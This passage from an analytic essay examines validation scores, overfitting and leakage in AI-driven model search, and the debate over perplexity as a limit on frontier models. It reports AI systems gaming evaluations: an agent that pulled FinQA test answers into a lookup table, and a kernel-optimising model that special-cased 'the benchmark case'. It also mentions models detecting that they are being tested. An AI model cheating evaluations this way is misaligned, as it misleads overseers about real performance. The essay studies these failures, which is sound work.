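| 100th, after five acceptances, eight candidates | 2.3 × 10¹² | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 94 | 4.4 |

The last row shows why REUSE can't test every idea on the validation set. In the main experiment, it built up a draft on a separate development set of 20,000 cases, whose scores the language model could see, and submitted the draft to the validation set only after a clear gain on the development set. In ten further runs with the same settings, it made about four such submissions per run. An accepted change could therefore combine several edits, so even with a REUSE log you can't tell which edit helped.

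The best scorer accepted changes on the validation score alone, although its language model also received the development scores. REUSE also screened changes on the 20,000 development cases, so part of the difference between 75 false changes and none may come from those additional cases rather than from the sign test.

Sun and colleagues tested how much the sign test contributes in ten runs with 10,000 validation cases. They cut the development set to 500 cases and submitted any candidate that scored better on it. With the sign test, REUSE rejected all nine worthless candidates that reached the validation set and accepted 47 real improvements. When they removed the test, they accepted every submission, including six worthless ones. The final gains with and without the test did not differ significantly.

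A variant that submitted one candidate to the validation set in every round accepted no false changes, but it accepted only 30 changes in 30 runs with 2,000 cases, an average of one per run.

### The price of certifying every step

A guarantee that every accepted change is an improvement gives little information about the total gain. REUSE also computes a lower bound on the gain from each accepted change and adds up the bounds. With 2,000 cases, the sum averaged 0.92 points, while the true gain averaged 7.02. Comparing the final pipeline directly with the first one gave a tighter lower bound of 3.10 points, because it allows for sampling error once instead of at every step. With 10,000 cases, the summed bound was 2.67 points and the direct bound was 5.33, against a true gain of 7.19. The direct comparison is therefore better for a developer interested only in the final product.

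Sun and colleagues prove that increasingly strict limits like these are necessary against a determined adversary. The adversary, who sees only the accept-or-reject decisions, attaches a different useless feature to each of many slightly improved candidates. Each acceptance reveals that the attached feature happens to look good on the validation cases. After enough acceptances, the adversary combines these features into a candidate with no real gain, which passes unless the threshold has risen with the number of acceptances. Blum and Hardt analysed the same voting procedure with scores instead of decisions. The proof covers a family of threshold rules similar to REUSE but not the sign test itself, and nothing in an ordinary search would lead it to behave this way.

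### What a log-score version would need

The sign test can't just count the points on which a candidate has the better log score. Suppose outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, the current model forecasts it exactly, and a candidate forecasts the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.8. The candidate gets the better log score on about 63 per cent of points, because most outcomes fall near the centre, where its density is higher. Its average score is still worse by 0.06 nats, because it falls further behind on the remaining points than it gets ahead on these. A search that counted wins would reward overconfidence, which a strictly proper score is supposed to prevent.

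A valid version has to test the average difference in log score. REUSE has an extension for this, but it requires scores between 0 and 1. Mixing each forecast with a small share of a fixed broad distribution would put limits on the log score, as described for the Ladder, and dividing by the range would bring it between 0 and 1. The search would then accept a candidate only if its average gain exceeded

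2L/(3n) + √( (2L/(3n))² + 2vL/n ),

where n is the number of validation points, L = ln(2/δ), and v is an upper confidence limit on the mean squared difference between the two scores.

For a yes-or-no outcome with 1 per cent mixing, the log score has a range of about 5.3 nats. If the differences between two similar models have a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, and δ is the same as in the worked example, the required gain is about 0.07 nats with 2,000 points and 0.015 nats with 10,000. A normal approximation would require only about 0.009 and 0.004 nats, respectively. The extension has to be stricter because even a bounded score can produce rare, large differences that the sample missed. By either standard, gains of a thousandth of a nat, like several that AutoStan's agent accepted, would be far too small.

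A log-score version would also need independent validation points. For a language model, this probably means treating each document as one point.

### Choosing the final entry on MLE-bench

False improvements can also mislead an agent when it chooses which model to submit. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turns 75 Kaggle competitions into tasks for AI agents. An agent has up to 24 hours to produce an entry, and wins a medal if the entry would have placed high enough among the human contestants. In competitions with at least 1,000 teams, bronze requires a place in the top 10 per cent. While working, the agent can check that its entry has a valid format but receives no score, so it has to hold back some of its training data and calculate a validation score itself.

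Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, measured how much relying on these validation scores lowered the agents' medal rates on 22 of the tasks. The agents normally used the scores both to guide the search and to pick the final entry, and won medals in roughly 40 to 47 per cent of attempts. When the researchers instead picked the final entry by its test score, medal rates rose by 9 to 13 percentage points.

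Also using test scores during the search did not further help the two agents with broader search strategies. It raised the total benefit to 15 and 16.6 points for the two greedy agents, which always build on the best candidate so far. Most of the loss therefore came from picking the wrong entry at the end rather than from searching in the wrong direction.

Toledo and colleagues call this gap of 9 to 13 points "systematic overfitting", but choosing by test score would raise the medal rate even without overfitting, because the same test cases are used to pick the entry and to decide its medal. The gap therefore includes best-of-many bias, and no selection rule that works without the test scores could recover all of it. The same applies to their finding that medal rates rose by about 10 points when they took the three entries with the best validation scores and counted whichever did best on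 the test set.

### Noise, faulty scores and copied answers

In the AIRA₂ experiments described in the previous section, performance kept improving once Hambardzumyan and colleagues scored every candidate themselves on one fixed, hidden validation set. They concluded that unreliable scores had caused most of the apparent overfitting in earlier work. The experiments do not show how much of this came from noisy splits and how much from faulty scoring code. In one case, a bug gave a perfect validation score regardless of the data split, so no correctly scored candidate could have beaten it. Keeping the scoring code outside the agent's control would prevent such an error, but a larger validation set would not.

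Hiding the labels doesn't help if the agent can find the answers elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran the system on 20 research tasks from the AIRS-Bench benchmark, and it beat the best published result on 11. When they read the code for those 11, they found problems in five. On FinQA, a set of finance questions, the agent had downloaded the original dataset, extracted the test answers and put them in a lookup table. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with the published record of 0.78. No significance test would have caught this, because the improvement on the test questions was real and would disappear only on new questions.

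### Measured gaps on FML-bench

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), which controlled the scoring from the start, gives another estimate of the gap between validation and test scores. It compared six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks. Every agent used GPT-5.4 and had 100 steps per task and three attempts. The agents saw only validation scores. At the end, the benchmark ran the version with the best validation score once on a hidden test set.

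To compare tasks, Zou and colleagues divided each improvement by the difference between the best and worst possible scores, so an increase in accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent would count as 0.1. The gap is the absolute difference between the improvements on the validation and test sets.

| Agent | Mean test improvement | Mean validation-test gap |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
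| Autoresearch | 0.192 | 0.033 |
| AIDE | 0.178 | 0.027 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.151 | 0.045 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| AIRA | 0.132 | 0.040 |

The average gap was between 13 and 30 per cent of the average improvement. This gap is an absolute difference, so it counts test scores that were better than expected as well as those that were worse, and is therefore not a measure of overfitting. Some of the tasks test how well a model copes with a change in the data, so the two scores could differ even without any selection. The benchmark also records any result below the starting point as zero, which hides how much harm a false improvement did.

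Autoresearch found its best version at step 91 of 100 on average, so it was still accepting changes near the end, when false improvements are most likely. Even so, its gap was close to the average for the six agents, and it almost tied for first place on the test set. Nobody scored its intermediate versions on the test data, so it is unknown how many of the changes it accepted were false improvements.

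## Accurate scores that favour the wrong model

A false improvement scores well by chance, so enough fresh data from the same source will expose it. No amount of such data will expose a bad choice based on an accurate score. An accurate score can favour the wrong model if the held-out data don't represent the conditions in which people will use the model, as with AutoStan's outlier-free validation points, or if the score measures something other than what they need.

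### Forecasting from an effect instead of a cause

Suppose X is a heater's setting, Y is the room's temperature and Z is the reading of a cheap thermometer, all measured as deviations from their averages in convenient units. X has a standard normal distribution. Y equals X plus independent noise with variance 1, and Z equals Y plus independent noise with variance 0.25.

The best forecast of Y from X is a normal distribution with mean X and variance 1, which has an expected log score of 1.42 nats. To forecast Y from Z, note that Y has variance 2, Z has variance 2.25 and their covariance is 2. The best forecast then has mean (2/2.25)Z, or 0.89Z, and variance 2 − 2²/2.25 = 0.22. Its expected log score is

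½ log(2πe × 0.22) = 0.67.

A search that must choose one input will pick Z, because the gap of 0.75 nats is about eleven standard errors even with only 200 held-out points. Z is also the right choice for someone who wants to know how warm the room is, because a thermometer reading is better evidence of that than the heater's setting.

Now suppose that someone moves the thermometer's needle by hand, independently of the room but with the same spread as before. The temperature does not respond. The error Y − 0.89Z now has variance 2 + 0.89² × 2.25 = 3.78, while the model still claims a variance of 0.22. Its expected score becomes

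½ log(2π × 0.22) + 3.78/(2 × 0.22) = 8.67.

| Inputs to the model | Expected log score, Z left alone (nats) | Expected log score, Z set by hand (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| X | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Z | 0.67 | 8.67 |
| X and Z | 0.61 | 7.81 |

A search that is allowed to use both inputs will use them, because that lowers the score to 0.61. The coefficient of X then falls from 1 to 0.2. Anyone who read the winning program to learn what the heater does would conclude that its effect is a fifth of its real size. The coefficient of 0.2 is correct only as a measure of how much X adds to a forecast once the thermometer reading is known.

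We cannot tell from held-out data of this kind whether X influences Y or Y influences X. A program that models the heater and the room together can draw X first and then Y given X, or Y first and then X given Y. Both versions give the same joint distribution, so both score 2.84 nats per pair. Even a strictly proper score cannot distinguish them, because two opposite accounts of cause and effect can both give the true distribution.

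### Changes in the inputs and changes in the relation

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used for scoring and the data the model is later used on. In the thermometer example, only the relation between Z and Y changes when someone sets Z. The distribution of Z stays exactly the same, so a routine check on that input would find nothing wrong.

When the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same, the problem is easier to fix. Suppose model A has a log loss of 1.00 nats on common cases and 3.00 on rare ones, while model B has 1.15 on both. If 5 per cent of the held-out cases are rare, A averages 1.10 and is selected. If 20 per cent of the cases encountered in use are rare, A averages 1.40 there and B is clearly better.

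The developer can correct for this without collecting new data by multiplying each rare case's score by 0.20/0.05 = 4 and each common case's by 0.80/0.95 = 0.84. The weighted averages then match those the models would get in use. The correction makes the score noisier, because in a set of 200 points, ten of them carry a fifth of the total weight. It also requires some rare cases in the held-out set, and it does not correct for a change in the relation between inputs and outcome.

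### Leakage and careless splits

Leakage means the model gets information during scoring that it will not have in use. For example, Z would leak if it were tomorrow's thermometer reading and the task were to forecast tomorrow's temperature. The Z model would still score 0.67 on the held-out records. In use, the reading would not exist yet, and a program that replaced it with the average value of Z would score 4.67, far worse than the 1.77 of a model with no inputs. Medical and business records contain many such columns, because staff often fill them in after the outcome is known.

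Cases that appear in both the training and held-out sets leak their outcomes directly. Suppose the outcomes are fair coin flips, but one held-out case in ten is also in the training set. A model that memorises the training set, giving 99 per cent to each remembered answer and 50 per cent elsewhere, will average a log loss of 0.62 nats, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50 per cent on every case. The gain of 0.07 nats is twice what the AutoStan agent got from its five spurious changes in the varying-slopes run, and it will vanish on new cases.

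A random split has a similar effect when observations come in groups. Suppose a dataset has many recordings from each of several people. Each person has an average level, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and their recordings vary around it with variance 1. One model identifies each person from quirks in their recordings and forecasts the average level it has learned for that person, while another does not use identity.

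| Model | Random split (nats) | New people (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises people | 1.42 | 2.42 |
| Ignores identity | 1.77 | 1.77 |

The random split puts recordings from the same people on both sides, so a model scores better if it can recognise them. The model has learned no level for a new person, and if it matches them to someone in the training set, its forecast is confident and wrong. Holding out whole people would have reversed the ranking and shown how little data there was. In the Kaggle competition that Roelofs and colleagues mentioned, which had about 4,000 brain recordings, a split by person has only seven people to divide.

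In a time series, neighbouring observations carry information about one another, so a random split makes forecasting look much easier than it is and rewards methods that rely on later values. Suppose a quantity moves each day by an independent standard normal step. After a random split, most held-out days lie between two training days, and the best forecast from those neighbours has variance 0.5 and scores 1.07 nats. A real forecaster does not have later values, and the best possible forecast then scores 1.42 nats for the next day and 3.12 for 30 days ahead. The remedy is to train on earlier data and score on later data, as Dürr did with the football matches.

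The split has to match the intended use, so neither rule applies everywhere. Scoring on known people is correct if a hospital will use the model only on patients it already has records for, and scoring on interpolated days is correct if the aim is to fill gaps in an old series.

### Faster programs that were fast only where someone measured

A search can exploit a narrow choice of test conditions without anyone asking it to. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) describes an experiment in which language models optimised kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The metric was speed as a share of the hardware's maximum, not a log score, so the study doesn't show how often a search on log scores fails this way. But it used the familiar loop, in which a model rewrote the kernel, a test program checked the kernel's answers and timed it on a few configurations, such as particular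 problem sizes, and the new version was kept if its combined score improved.

Gallego ran 65 such searches with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, on 22 tasks from scientific computing and cryptography. After each search, he timed the final kernel on one configuration that had not been used for feedback. In 53 searches, the kernel became at least 5 per cent faster on the scored configurations, but in 16 of these (30 per cent) the gain did not carry over to the held-out one.

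| Why the gain did not carry over | Gains | Example | Speed-up where scored | Speed-up on the held-out configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for the scored configurations only | 9 | Opus 4.7, cryptographic sums | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Wrong code for other configurations | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cryptographic lookups | 36.5 | Wrong answers |
| Method suited to the scored data | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorting into buckets | 6.87 | 1.02 |
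| No room left for improvement | 2 | Opus 4.7, wave simulation | 1.26 | 1.00 |

In the first example, every scored configuration had the parameter d set to 2. Opus wrote a fast path for that value, which it called "the benchmark case", and left a slower general path for other values. With d set to 3, the new kernel was slower than the original. The timings were accurate, and repeating them on the same configurations would have confirmed the eightfold gain.

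A reviewer could spot that fast path by reading the code, but another of the nine cases had no such path. Opus had rewritten a subroutine that each thread ran three times in the scored mode and 15 times in the held-out mode. The 15 runs exhausted the processor's fastest memory, and the new kernel ran at 2.10 times the original's speed in the scored mode and 0.34 times in the held-out mode. Opus never mentioned the held-out mode in ten rounds of recorded reasoning.

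The figure of 30 per cent slightly overstates the searches' failures, because in two of the 16 cases both the old and the new kernel already ran near the hardware's limit. Without those two, the share is 26 per cent. But the figure also understates failures in another respect, because the descriptions of three tasks mistakenly disclosed the held-out configuration. Four winning kernels contained code written specially for that configuration, and all four counted as successes.

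Gallego used this mistake to study leakage by rerunning the three tasks with and without the disclosure, changing nothing else. Without the disclosure, none of the four special cases reappeared, and for one task GPT-5.5's speed-up on the held-out configuration fell from 2.31 to 0.68. A developer who monitored only the pass rate would not have noticed the leak, because the overall share of kernels that passed the held-out test stayed about the same. Special code only mattered where the held-out configuration needed different arithmetic.

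The disclosure also suggests that adding the held-out configuration to those the search scores would be only a limited fix, because the models would probably have written a fast path for it too. Gallego recommends keeping the held-out conditions secret and varying something that a program cannot list in advance. In the bucket-sorting task, he changed the distribution of the input numbers. No model had written a special case for it, although two had chosen methods that lost most of their advantage after the change.

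As a related precaution, *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires a new method for any of its 140 machine-learning tasks to work in at least three settings, which may differ in dataset, environment or model size. It combines the results by a geometric mean, so scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, while three scores of 0.6 give 0.6. Before using a smaller version of a task to save computing time, Lyu and colleagues check that established methods keep their published order on it. A developer could run the same check before using five-minute training runs to predict the results of long ones. Lyu and colleagues find that current agents are better at tuning existing methods than at inventing new ones that work across settings.

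### Perplexity as a yardstick for frontier models

The most prominent held-out log score in late 2026 is that of the largest language models. Perplexity is the exponential of the log score per token. A model with a perplexity of 8 gives the actual next token a probability of 1/8 on geometric average, the same as if it treated eight tokens as equally likely. Because the exponential preserves order, perplexity ranks models as the log score does.

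On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity, a form of the held-out log score, as a measure of progress that all developers could share. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the techniques of modern AI mostly draw on an ability that comes from one process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. Better prediction should therefore indicate more of that ability. He asked developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Developers would cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

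The proposal has practical advantages. A log score does not reach a ceiling as benchmarks do, and it may signal new abilities before anyone has designed a test for them. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training.

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed held-out set from its own codebase. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. If those figures are in nats, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), published by the independent evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to the data. In that fit, log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

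OpenAI's leaders later called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be or who would check that developers respected it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

A private codebase used as the held-out text is unlikely to have leaked into another company's training data, but other companies cannot score their models on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published scores may not account for this. Reporting scores in bits per byte would remove that problem. Critics also suspected that recent models score well partly because developers now train them on more code.

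### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic responded on 4 December by publishing its own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls the log score an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But Kaplan sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

His main objection is that the log score leaves out what reinforcement learning adds. The table below compares log scores before reinforcement learning with the finished models' results on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale where higher is better. The figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange.

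| Model | Log score before reinforcement learning | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' log scores are not comparable because each company used its own text and units. Among OpenAI's models, though, a limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Kaplan concludes that the log score tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

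Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make the score look worse than it should. For example, they could change how the step size shrinks at the end of training, or train the model on an objective other than next-token prediction. Customers pay for finished products and would not notice.

This objection concerns a developer who wants a high log score in order to stay above a limit. The earlier searches sought a low score, and strict propriety favours honest forecasts in that case. It doesn't prevent a developer from raising the score, since anyone can forecast badly on purpose. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity however capable it is otherwise.

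The remaining objection is about safety: a limit on the first stage of training would encourage developers to take smaller models and apply more reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can train a model to maximise scores instead of doing the intended task. Anthropic compared four models that had entered the later stages of training together. The average rating for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Four models from one company are weak evidence, and the largest also showed the most signs of detecting that it was being tested, which may have improved its behaviour.

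### How well the log score predicts performance on tasks

Kaplan's examples show that the link between the log score and capability can break, but seven hand-picked models can't show how strong it usually is. Ivanov measured it on 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He computed each base model's log-perplexity on text written after all the models' training data ended, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and fitted the formula

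capability index = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date.

The formula explained 90 per cent of the variation in the index, which is strong evidence that the log score carries information about capability, although part of the fit comes from release date. For models with the same perplexity, the index rose by 6.9 points a year (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52 per cent of that progress would have occurred without any improvement in perplexity.

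Ivanov infers that a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if his findings also hold for the leading companies' models. The real effect might be smaller, because a limit would encourage developers to shift effort to the later stages of training. His results were similar for code, web pages and other text, which makes the criticism of OpenAI's choice of code less worrying.

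The ratio between changes in the two measures also varies. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the log score fell by 0.002 and the index rose by 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's strongest internal model, the log score fell by 0.012, six times as much, but the index rose by only 6.9 points. According to 机器之心, METR likewise found no acceleration in OpenAI's capability scores to match the sevenfold acceleration in its log scores.

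Even without reinforcement learning, a better log score need not mean more correct answers. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025), which focuses on multiple-choice tests, notes that researchers can predict the log score of larger models far more reliably than their performance on tasks. Part of the difficulty is that a wrong answer can gain more probability than the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.20 and the most likely wrong answer 0.15. After more training, these rise to 0.30 and 0.35. The log score of the correct answer improves from 1.61 to 1.20 nats, but the model now picks the wrong answer. Such reversals may average out over many questions, but they make the results on any one test harder to predict.

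### What matching held-out data can repair

A defender of the log score can reply that most of these failures come from the held-out data, and that a different scoring rule would not have prevented them. In the thermometer example, the CRPS also favours the thermometer model on data where nobody has touched the needle, with a score of 0.27 against 0.56 for the heater model (lower is better). On data where someone has set the needle at random, both rules favour the heater model. Its CRPS is 0.56 against 1.33 for the thermometer model, and its log score is 1.42 against 8.67. The same applies to grouped data and time series, where holding out whole people or later dates corrects the ranking under any sensible rule.

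But suitable data may not exist. Nobody has outcomes from next year or from an untried policy, and an experiment to get them may be slow, costly or unethical. Scoring on the most recent period is a reasonable substitute for scoring on future data as long as the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, but we cannot be sure of that from past data alone.

Suitable data also stop being a safe check once a search receives scores on them. A developer then needs either additional conditions that are kept out of the search or new conditions for each round.

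If the scoring rule ranks errors in the wrong order for the user, better data would not help, and the developer needs a different proper rule. New text would not make perplexity a valid limit on capability either, because GPT-4o and o3 would probably still predict it about equally well before reinforcement learning. To measure what reinforcement learning adds, evaluators have to test the finished model on tasks. Kaplan proposes using such tests alongside the log score, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A developer could hide a model's ability on those tests too, but Kaplan argues that this would be harder, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or deceive auditors who work inside the company.
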